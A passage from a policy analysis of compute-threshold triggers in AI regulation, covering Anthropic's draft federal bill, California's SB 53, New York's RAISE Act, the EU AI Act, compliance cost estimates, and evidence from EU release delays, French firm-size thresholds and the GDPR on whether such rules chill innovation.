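In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals written mainly for the federal government. The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and meet the revenue or spending condition described above. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The framework adds that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a capability threshold might make sense.

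On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. The next day, David Sacks wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation, Sacks argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times below the leading models, and that smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to absorb than the big laboratories would (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

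Safety advocates had the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, chiefly because it made dangerous models hard to block and let evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic's public response mostly addressed these critics. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws.

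Whether Sacks was right depends largely on whether the draft includes the framework's second condition. EconoTimes does not mention a second condition, but Anthropic's descriptions suggest that the draft includes it. A spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

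But the framework's defined term is "Covered Developer", whereas a passage of the draft that Hashim quotes refers to "the frontier developer". California's law defines "frontier developer" without a revenue condition. If the draft combined California's structure with a line at 10^25, some start-ups would have duties under it.

Suppose first that the second condition applies to everything, so the law covers perhaps eight to 12 companies. Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would add only those with large AI revenues or research budgets whose biggest model falls between the two figures, such as the firm in the opening section with $10 billion in revenue and a model at 5 × 10^25. People don't usually call such companies start-ups, although a young laboratory that spent more than $1 billion a year on research would meet the second condition, while an independent developer would fall far short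 of it.

Now suppose that the compute line is the only test. Kumar and Manning's highest forecast for 2028 is 306 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide. Even if a different Californian start-up trained each one, those start-ups would be about 7 percent of the 4,200 that the venture capital association counted in the state in 2024. The claim that the line would catch "most of Silicon Valley" is therefore wrong for the next few years, whether or not it is combined with another test.

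Sacks wrote "eventually", and he has a point about a line that nobody adjusts. At the 8-bit price above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $6 million, which many start-ups could raise. If a dollar buys 30 percent more operations each year, the cost falls to $1 million in about seven years. A great many small companies could then afford to cross a 10^25 line if it had no size condition and was never revised. The framework includes a size condition and provides for revising the line.

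His comparison with the leading models is correct if they are at about 10^27. But the same complaint will soon apply to the states' threshold, because at 4.1-fold growth a year, the largest runs will be 100 times above 10^26 by about mid-2028. A model 100 times below the leaders also isn't necessarily harmless. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is skilled at exploiting software flaws, probably lies between the two thresholds.

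The draft could have reduced the duties of some start-ups. Hashim writes that it would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company with hardly any sales and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties under those laws. If Congress replaced them with a law with the framework's scope, that company would have no duties unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

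### The other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, set its line at more than 10^26 operations and kept the heavier duties for companies above the revenue and spending levels described in the previous section. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) adds that regulators could adjust the thresholds by rule, though the sponsors' summary mentions only raising them. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That description fits the upper tiers, but the lowest tier had no revenue condition, so it would have grown as more developers passed 10^26 operations.

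Hashim and colleagues compare what the revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would require of developers, but not where each would draw its line. These requirements affect how much it matters that more developers cross the line. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so harmless models over the line would have to wait for approval along with dangerous ones. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies, and covering 100 companies would take far more evaluators than covering a dozen. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so even if Congress chose a higher line, developers above 10^26 operations could still have duties in California, New York and Illinois.

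## What compliance costs a covered developer

David Sacks argued that the costs of a 10^25 threshold would be harder for smaller firms to absorb than for the big laboratories. Whether he is right depends on how large the costs are and how much of them is the same for every developer, regardless of size.

### An itemized estimate from 2023

The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, estimated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* that compliance would cost between €0.8 million and €1.4 million per model. It published the analysis in December 2023, just before the EU's final negotiation on the AI Act. The estimate is based on the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, the strictest version then under discussion, which placed the same duties on general-purpose models of every size.

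Compliance adds €0.82 million to the cost of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, or 1.34 percent of the investment in the model. Internal evaluation accounts for €362,500, which pays five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, including two researchers on €424,906 a year, the highest advertised salary The Future Society found. External evaluation adds €101,162, which covers ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, the evaluator's overheads, help from the developer's own staff and an allowance for a one in ten chance of repeating the evaluation. Documentation and a quality management system (written procedures for ensuring a company follows the rules) add the remaining €360,000.

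| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

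Investment grows 33-fold between the smallest model and the largest, while compliance costs grow by only 72 percent. Compliance costs as a percentage of investment therefore depend heavily on the investment figures, which are high for a small developer. The Future Society assumes €41.4 million in labor for every model, based on half of OpenAI's reported staff costs in 2022. That is two-thirds of the investment in the smallest model in the table. If a team costing €5 million trained the same model, compliance would cost a little over 3 percent of the investment.

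The estimate also includes the full price of the chips. For the smallest model, hardware and energy come to about €19 million, although the training run would cost about $1.4 million with chips rented at the rates assumed earlier. The Future Society argues that leading developers often have to buy chips because cloud companies lack large enough clusters, and that raising this capital is the real obstacle. But a company can train later models on the same chips, so counting their full price against one model understates compliance's share of the cost. A start-up that rents its chips might finish the project for €10 million, and the same €0.82 million for compliance would be about 8 percent of the total.

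The Future Society used these results to recommend tougher binding requirements than those under negotiation. Some of its assumptions raise the estimated cost, which works against its case. It used San Francisco salaries, which are usually two to three times European ones, and counted the five staff as additional to the testers that developers already employed. But it called its result an upper bound, which is doubtful for the law that eventually passed, because the estimate includes nothing for protecting a model against theft and the EU's code of practice has detailed requirements for that.

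### Fixed costs and small developers

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk start at 10^25 FLOP, so the middle row of the table is the most relevant today. The next table holds The Future Society's compliance cost for such a model fixed, at about $1.06 million using its exchange rate, and varies the cost of the project. The last three rows assume a small developer that spends $10 million on staff.

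| How the developer gets its computing | Computing | Staff | Compliance as a share of computing and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the chips, as in the 2023 estimate | $208 million | $45 million | 0.4% |
| Rents older chips | $14 million | $10 million | 4% |
| Rents newer chips and trains at 8 bits | $6 million | $10 million | 7% |
| Does the same in three years, if a dollar buys 30 percent more operations each year | $3 million | $10 million | 8% |

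Cheaper computing raises compliance costs as a share of a project's budget because it shrinks the budget but not the fees for evaluators and lawyers. A company that spends the same budget on training a larger model will see little change. The change affects companies crossing the threshold for the first time, because the budget needed to cross it falls every year. AI may also make some compliance work cheaper, especially drafting documents and running routine tests, but it does less to reduce the cost of independent evaluators.

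Large developers can also spread some costs over several models. The Future Society's estimate includes about €330,000 per model for a new quality management system, but a company only has to set one up once. If it releases four models at 10^25 FLOP, the average cost per model falls from €0.98 million to about €0.73 million. A start-up with a single model has to recover the whole amount from that model.

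Start-ups may also pay more for the same work. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of 628 German AI start-ups, explains that they may need outside consultants or lawyers, and that those new to regulated markets have more to learn. They also face these costs while they still depend on investors. The study concerns a different part of the AI Act, but the same reasons apply to a young company with a large model.

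The revenue test in the American state laws largely avoids this problem. A developer with sales just above $500 million could spend $5 million a year on compliance, several times The Future Society's estimate for one model, and use only about 1 percent of its sales. Sacks's point about smaller firms is therefore right for a compute threshold alone, but much weaker when the rule also has a revenue or spending condition.

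### Figures for high-risk systems

Some widely quoted cost figures for the AI Act cover its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring programs, not its rules based on compute thresholds.

*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is about the code of practice for general-purpose models. The only cost it gives is an estimate from Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year afterwards. The article correctly says this is for a high-risk system, but readers could easily mistake it for the cost of following the code. According to the article, the code itself says only that assessing and mitigating systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

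Several similar figures come from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, conducted with two consultancies for the European Commission. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS explained that setting up a quality management system from scratch could cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. Only providers of high-risk systems need one, and only a company without one would pay the full amount. The appliedAI Institute repeats a related figure from the same research, €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for a company with 50 employees and one product.

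CEPS was correcting the Center for Data Innovation, which had warned that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. The center had also estimated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025, apparently by applying a 17 percent compliance cost to all AI spending. CEPS had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. That assumption reduces the €30 billion to about €3 billion, and subtracting the cost of compliance work that companies already do would reduce it further.

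Ben Mueller, who wrote the center's study, defended including the quality management system. Commission staff replied that counting it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Mueller also said the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk, and later evidence partly supports him. The appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 25 percent of the start-ups it could classify as high-risk, while the Commission had forecast 5 to 15 percent of systems. But the institute classified each start-up by its riskiest product, which makes the share higher than a count of products would.

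Exceeding 10^25 FLOP does not by itself impose any of these costs on a model's developer. If the developer also sells a hiring program built on that model, it has both sets of duties. The Future Society openly borrowed the high-risk figure because draft Article 28b called for a quality management system, but the final Act requires one only from providers of high-risk systems. Removing the cost of that system lowers the estimate for a 10^25 model by a third, to about €0.65 million, though writing the safety framework that the code requires would add back some of the cost.

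### Estimates for the American laws

Legislative fiscal analyses mostly estimate what a bill will cost the government. California's Assembly Committee on Appropriations did not estimate developers' costs in its August 2025 analysis of SB 53. It reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and that another agency wanted $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster. Legislators later dropped the bill's audit requirement and assigned incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so the state's costs may have changed.

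Under the New York State Senate's amendment, each large frontier developer must pay a share of the state's costs. If New York's office also cost $2 million a year and five to eight companies split that cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $400,000. That could be more than some of them spend on the paperwork.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) estimated that complying with the bill would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours of developers' own work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, got these figures by asking leading chatbots to read the bill. He opposed the bill, and he was writing in June 2025 about a version that required regular outside audits, which the enacted law does not.

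Even the highest of these figures is modest for a company with $500 million in sales. In an analysis of California's privacy rules, economists put lawyers' wages at about $100 an hour, and at that rate 2,810 hours cost about $283,000. The same hours from outside lawyers, at an assumed $500 an hour, would cost $1.4 million. Developers below the revenue line have much less to do. If writing the short release report and setting up an incident procedure took a lawyer 100 hours at the lower rate, the work would cost about $10,000.

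The wage figure comes from Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), in which he tried the chatbot method on rules that already had official estimates. One was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed federal rule that would have required quarterly reports under Biden's executive order. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, which is about 333 hours each for 15 companies or 1,000 hours each for five.

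Industry groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau that its estimate was far too low. The three chatbots Rinehart tried gave first-year figures of about 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He suggests that official estimates are generally too optimistic, but chatbot figures that differ fourfold are weak support for that. He calls all the estimates "heroic". Official estimates have a poor record in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

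In Illinois's yearly audits, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the framework requirements, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which gives no price. The certification company BSI (2025) charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system under the EU's Act, so The Future Society's figure of $3,000 a day for an expert evaluator looks reasonable. At that rate, four auditors working for 30 days would cost $360,000, not counting the time of the staff who answer their questions. Few people can audit a frontier developer, so the real price could be much higher.

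None of these sources estimates what developers pay under SB 53, the RAISE Act as amended or the EU code as published. The Future Society and Rinehart both estimated costs for drafts that lawmakers later changed, and the audit figure above is only a rough calculation.

### Work that developers already do

The cost of complying with a law is what a company spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. This may be small for the largest developers. Senator Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. New York's legislature also found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, though not all gave enough consistent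 information.

A developer that already complies with one state's law has less to do to comply with the next. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster expects the amendment to make compliance in several states easier for large frontier developers. A developer can use the same framework in California and New York, although New York adds a fee, a disclosure statement and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

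If the duties require a safety program that costs $10 million a year, a laboratory that already spends $9 million on such a program would pay $1 million more. The retailer from the earlier example, which trained a large model to help shoppers, may have no program and would have to pay the full $10 million. Developers that a law covers by mistake will often pay the most in new costs, because a company with a harmless model has had little reason to build a program against catastrophic risk.

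What companies would do without the law can also change. Anthropic warned that competition might give laboratories growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. If the laboratory above would otherwise have cut its spending from $9 million to $4 million, the law costs it $6 million a year, of which $5 million preserves existing safety work and $1 million adds to it. Supporters of a law can't consistently claim that it requires almost nothing new and prevents a great deal of harm, unless they expect companies to cut back without the law or think that publishing existing work makes a large difference. In the earlier break-even formula, a law that changes nothing has both a cost and an effectiveness near zero.

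### Delay, security and legal risk

Delay may cost a developer more than paperwork and testing staff. The Future Society's estimate includes the cost of the people who evaluate a model but not the cost of waiting for them. It assumed that an outside evaluation of a 10^26 model would take three months and that nine in ten such models would need a second one, which makes an average of 5.7 months. If investors expect a return of 10 percent a year on the €2 billion they have put in, a wait that long costs them about €95 million, 67 times The Future Society's whole estimate for the model.

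The true figure would be lower, because developers already spend time testing and can do some of the work before training ends. Each week of extra delay still costs about €3.8 million, compared with about €117,000 for a 10^24 model with €61 million invested in it. The cost of delay therefore grows with the investment, while the cost of paperwork hardly does, so large developers have more reason to worry about an approval process than about a reporting rule. However, a start-up that is running out of money could still fail during the wait, even if each week costs it less.

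The MONITOR Act would make a developer wait for official permission, which neither SB 53 nor the EU code does. The delay would depend on how quickly officials worked, so hiring more evaluators would not necessarily help a developer whose application was in a queue.

Security could also cost more than all the items in the 2023 estimate. Ten security engineers on the top salary in that estimate would cost €4.2 million a year, before equipment. Most developers of closed models would pay for much of this anyway to protect their most valuable asset from theft. The new cost is that of any protection the EU code requires against professional hackers beyond what makes commercial sense. This may be large for a company whose model is far behind the best, unless the code's exemption from the security duties applies.

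Legal risk depends on the size of the penalty and how easily a careful company could break the rules by mistake. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that SB 53 could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. A 5 percent chance of that fine has an expected cost of $50,000. For the EU's €15 million maximum for smaller companies, the same chance works out to €750,000, nearly as much as The Future Society's total for a 10^24 model. A company would probably spend more than the expected cost on lawyers to avoid a fine that could bankrupt it.

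The three groups asked that developers get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but SB 53 includes no such period. A grace period would have reduced the cost of honest mistakes without changing who was covered, though it would help little if a developer failed to report an incident when people were already in danger.

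## Whether triggers have slowed innovation

A rule chills innovation if it makes developers build, release or invest less than they otherwise would. Compliance costs alone don't show this, because a developer can pay for audits and paperwork and still build everything it had planned. Opponents predicted a chilling effect from SB 1047 in 2024 and from the EU's code of practice in 2025. The first prediction couldn't be tested because Newsom vetoed the bill, but SB 53 has now been in force for 11 months, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied for 16.

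### Signs to look for

Nobody can observe a model that a company decided not to train, but a rule that discourages developers should have some visible effects. Each effect could also have other causes, so each needs its own comparison.

| Possible sign | Comparison needed | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs that stop just under a line | Runs just below the line and just above it, before and after the law | Budgets and chip supplies that run out at about that size |
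| Companies moving away | AI developers and other technology firms in the same place | Rents, taxes, the search for staff |
| Late or withheld releases | The same model in a market with the rule and a similar one without it | Privacy law, missing languages, a shortage of chips |
| Open-weight developers keeping new models closed | Developers above the line and below it | A wish to charge for access |
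| Less money raised | Start-ups near the line and similar ones well below it | Interest rates, investors' changing tastes |

Some of these signs would be better evidence of avoidance than of lost innovation. A developer that cut a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 to escape the American laws would give up 18 percent of its computing. If algorithms double in efficiency every 16 months, the slower of the rates mentioned earlier, those gains would make up the loss in under five months. Staying below the threshold for years would mean giving up far more computing, because the largest runs have been growing about fourfold a year.

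The $500 million revenue threshold gives companies even less reason to limit their growth. If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar in sales, it gains by staying under the threshold only if its sales would otherwise fall between $500 million and $525 million. A company whose sales double every year would probably go from below that range to above it in a single year.

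The small number of developers makes any effect hard to detect. Perhaps six to 12 companies have trained a model above 10^26 operations. Suppose there are 12, each with a 10 percent chance of abandoning a large model in a given year for ordinary reasons, and the law doubles that chance. The probability of seeing at most one abandoned model in a year would be 66 percent without the law and 27 percent with it. That result would therefore be only weak evidence that the law had no effect, favoring that view by about 2.4 to one.

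### Why an investment boom settles little

Investors have put enormous sums into AI while these laws were coming into force, and it is tempting to treat that as a refutation. But the chilling claim compares what happened with what would have happened without the rule:

effect of the rule = actual investment − investment without the rule.

If investment rises from $100 billion to $160 billion but would have reached $170 billion without the rule, the rule has reduced investment by $10 billion, even though investment grew. Likewise, a fall in investment would not prove that the rule slowed innovation, because investment might have fallen anyway.

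To estimate the missing figure, economists look for a group that the rule doesn't affect. For example, start-ups planning runs above the line might raise 50 percent more than the year before, while similar start-ups well below it raise 70 percent more. If funding for both groups had previously grown at the same rate, the gap of 20 percentage points is an estimate of the rule's effect.

Frontier developers outside SB 53 are hard to find for comparison, because nearly every American company that trains models above 10^26 operations does business in California. Start-ups far below that threshold are a poor comparison because they mostly sell applications or adapt other companies' models, and investors may favor or abandon them for reasons unrelated to the law.

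### California since January 2026

SB 53 did not stop frontier AI development. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes striking advances in areas from mathematics to coding in the year after the law passed. But a delay of a few weeks per model could easily go unnoticed.

Open-weight releases have continued too. Amazon, whose revenue is many times the threshold, published the weights of Ergo, a model about as capable as the best closed models of June 2026. SB 53 gave Amazon little reason to withhold Ergo because it does not make developers responsible for other people's versions of their models, which SB 1047 would have done.

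No frontier developer appears to have named SB 53 as its reason for leaving California. This is only weak evidence that the law has not slowed innovation, because New York and Illinois have similar laws and leaving would do little to reduce a developer's duties. A developer that found those duties burdensome would do better to lobby Congress to override the state laws.

In June 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, published a blueprint for a federal framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology examined provision by provision. The blueprint would put rules like SB 53's into federal law and override the states' own rules. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask Congress to make those duties national if it found them crippling, though it may also have been trying to head off stricter ones.

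There was little reason to expect a large effect from SB 53. The state approaches that became law mirror what the industry already did, as CSIS points out, so most covered companies had few plans to change. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws, John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules about how to build it to keep up. A law that required a particular training method or safeguard might block a better one, whereas a company that must describe its methods can still change them.

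Bailey's argument is about how the laws are designed and doesn't depend on measurements of their effects. It also applies only to the duties California chose. A lack of visible harm from SB 53 would be weak evidence that an approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's is harmless.

We may not soon have better evidence of whether triggers discourage AI development. Singer and colleagues see SB 53's purpose as giving the state evidence about AI risks. Safety frameworks and incident reports provide that, but they won't show which projects companies dropped. California would have to request that information separately, perhaps by collecting developers' training plans in confidence and comparing them a year later with what they trained.

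### Late releases in Europe

Europe offers a better comparison, because companies often release the same model in the United States, the EU and Britain, and anyone can check the dates. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026), by John Lidiard and three colleagues, compares the dates for 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

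| Compared with the United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days, web app only | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The 71-day wait was for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. European developers could build applications on the model from the first day, so the wait affected people who wanted to use Anthropic's own website.

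The study found 68 cases, evidently counting a model twice if both markets were affected. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. Regulation therefore appears to account for about four in five cases, which at first sight strongly supports the chilling claim.

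But the regulation was mostly data protection law, especially its restrictions on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than those that handle text. A compute threshold would not produce that pattern, because it depends on the number of operations, whatever data they process. Data protection law has no compute threshold, so a developer could not avoid it by training a smaller model. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or stopped any release.

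The timing is also evidence against the AI Act being the main cause. European users had access to Claude 3 Opus on the web by mid-May 2024, before the EU adopted the Act and more than a year before its duties for general-purpose models applied. Those duties were in force for only the last ten months of the eight years the researchers studied.

The British figures help separate the effects of the EU's AI Act from those of its data protection rules, because Britain has broadly similar data protection rules but no AI Act. If the Act were keeping models out of the EU, the gap in delays and refusals between the EU and Britain should have widened after August 2025. In the first five months of 2026, neither market had any delays or refusals among public releases.

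That record is encouraging but short. At the eight-year average of about four releases a month, the four companies would have released 20 models in that time. Even if each model still had an 11 percent chance of reaching the EU late or not at all, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no such cases. The companies probably release models faster now, which would make the record stronger evidence. But delays were already declining, so the Act might have slowed the improvement without reversing it.

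Even if the AI Act did delay a release, the 10^25 FLOP trigger may not be the reason. A company might hold a model back because it had not finished its copyright policy or its summary of the training data, both of which the Act also requires for general-purpose models far below the trigger. To isolate the trigger's effect, researchers would have to check whether, among models released since August 2025, those above 10^25 FLOP reached the EU later, relative to Britain, than those below it. There have been too few delays so far for this comparison to show much.

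Developers may also have released models without doing all the paperwork. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had assessed 39 public summaries of training data and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Many of the summaries named Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without giving the version used, so readers could not tell which pages a model had learned from. A duty that companies can neglect without consequence gives them little reason to stay out of the market. The Commission can now fine companies that neglect this one, but Lidiard and colleagues' data ended before those powers began.

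Euronews (2026) reported in July that companies increasingly gave EU rules as the main reason for late or missing products, most commonly the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for large platforms), the AI Act and data protection law. Companies know their own reasons better than outsiders do, but they have an interest in blaming a law they want changed. Their complaints also cover many products besides new models, including features tied to a phone or a search engine, which the compute line doesn't affect.

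Rules made outside Europe have also kept models from Europeans. OpenAI offered GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, and Anthropic offered Claude Mythos, only to selected organizations. US export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, a model it had made widely available. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

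Fear of losing developers has still affected European policy. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes one interpretation of the EU's recent changes to the AI Act, which is that they try to protect citizens without driving away developers and the businesses that use their systems. Critics call the changes a surrender to lobbying, and either interpretation could be right even if no developer has left.

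### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have studied size thresholds in other industries, where they have far more data. In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Unlike the United States, France has a conspicuous bulge in the number of firms with just under 50 employees.

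Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what the threshold costs. They built a model in which better managers run larger firms, and estimated that a regulatory burden equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor would produce the firm sizes observed. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms gained.

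The gain to small firms is relevant to AI because a size threshold burdens an exempt company's larger competitors. Under SB 53, a start-up with little revenue competes with laboratories that must write safety frameworks, but it does not have to write one itself. This gives the start-up a small advantage, because the duties are light, whereas opponents had predicted harm to start-ups.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used patents to test whether the same French threshold discourages invention. Their sample had 182,347 firms and 1.66 million observations, according to *Regulation and Innovation*, a summary from the Brazilian university IDP. They found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees.

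Firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the study added a stronger test based on export demand. If German demand for pumps rises, a French firm that exports pumps there has a new reason to innovate that it did nothing to create. Most firms patented more after such increases, but firms just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because growth would have brought them under the regulations.

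Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect. The burden was equivalent to a tax of about 2.6 percent on profits, and it reduced innovation by around 5.7 percent, lowering annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the loss came from firms innovating less after they reached a certain size. VoxEU's *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*, a summary for general readers, concludes that the usual estimates of regulatory costs are too low because they leave out innovation.

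The loss was confined to minor inventions. A firm gains little from an invention that takes it just over the threshold, to 51 employees, but one that takes it to 500 is still worth pursuing. Aghion and colleagues found no decline in radical patents, which they identified by how often later patents cited them and how novel their wording was. However, they note that an earlier study by Griffith and Macartney found the reverse when it compared multinational companies' subsidiaries in countries with different job protection laws.

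These studies show that a threshold can discourage innovation even when the burden looks modest. Their percentages do not carry over to frontier AI, mainly because French firms' regulatory costs rise as the firms grow, which works like a tax on further growth, while much of SB 53's cost is fixed. If its duties cost $5 million, a developer with $500 million in sales and $100 million in profit would lose 5 percent of that profit, about twice the French burden. A developer with ten times the sales and profit would lose half a percent. In the French model, most of the lost innovation comes from large firms that continue to innovate less, and that loss would nearly disappear.

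A French firm can also stay at 49 employees for decades and do well in its market, but a frontier developer that kept its training runs below 10^26 operations would fall further behind its competitors every year. Because training runs grow several times larger from one generation to the next, a developer that crosses the threshold will usually go well past it, like the French firm with the radical invention.

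The EU's threshold is a closer match. It is ten times lower, so compliance takes a larger share of a project's budget, and a developer has to evaluate each new model that crosses it. A company that has finished one large model might decide that a slightly different version for lawyers or programmers isn't worth another round of tests. If the French pattern holds, the EU's duties would discourage these minor releases more than flagship models. GovAI's count of late releases could miss versions that developers decided not to make.

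### Apps after the EU's privacy law

A law with no size threshold had a much more visible effect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and applied to an app made by one person as well as to Facebook. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the months after the law took effect.

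Many apps have hardly any users, so Janssen and colleagues also estimated the value of the missing ones. Some apps that look unpromising become great successes, and nobody can predict which. Using a model, they estimated the long-run loss to consumers at about a third of the benefit consumers got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

The GDPR applied to any app that served Europeans, wherever it came from, so there was no large group of similar apps that the law clearly did not cover. The comparison was therefore mainly between the periods before and after the law. Other changes in the app store could account for some of the decline, though a fall by half within a few months is hard to explain without the law.

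This study gives little reason to worry about a trigger set at 10^26 operations. An app can cost almost nothing to make, so even a few hours with a lawyer might cost more than its maker ever expected to earn, but nobody trains a frontier model on that kind of budget. The study is much more relevant to proposals that would reach small developers, such as testing every model for dangerous abilities or applying California's proposed baseline standards to literally "all AI companies". Many developers would give up under those proposals. Most of them would be harmless, and some might have gone on to make something valuable.

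As training gets cheaper, a low compute threshold with no size condition would gradually move from the first situation to the second. The burden on frontier developers today is therefore a poor guide to the threshold's effects if Congress or the EU left it unchanged for a decade.

### Whether clear rules help

Some supporters of regulation claim the opposite, that rules help innovation. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that many Americans do not trust AI and that only swift legislation can restore their trust and let American technology flourish. For instance, a hospital might buy a system sooner if it knew the developer had to publish and follow a safety plan.

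Testing the claim that a law increases adoption by building trust requires a comparison, as does testing the claim that it chills innovation. If adoption rises after a law takes effect, better and cheaper models may be the reason. Comparing California with Texas would not help much, because a developer that publishes a safety framework to satisfy California publishes it for everyone. A hospital in Houston can read the same document as one in Los Angeles, so adoption could be identical in both states even if the law had increased trust in both.

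The decline in European delays is the best evidence for a narrower version of the claim. Lidiard and colleagues suggest that it may partly reflect greater certainty, as regulators in the EU and Britain clarified how data protection law applied to language models. Their other explanation is that the companies had turned from research organizations into commercial ones, with established compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere. Both explanations could be true, and the overall figures cannot distinguish their effects.

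If certainty did help, it came from clarifying an existing law rather than introducing a new one. Britain had fewer delays than the EU over the whole period, and GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced data protection law more aggressively and took longer to explain it. For the AI Act, the equivalent step would be to give providers a faster, more predictable way to contest the 10^25 presumption, as the people who drafted the code's safety chapter have already requested. Researchers could then check whether models just above the threshold reached Europe sooner after the change, using models just below it as the comparison.
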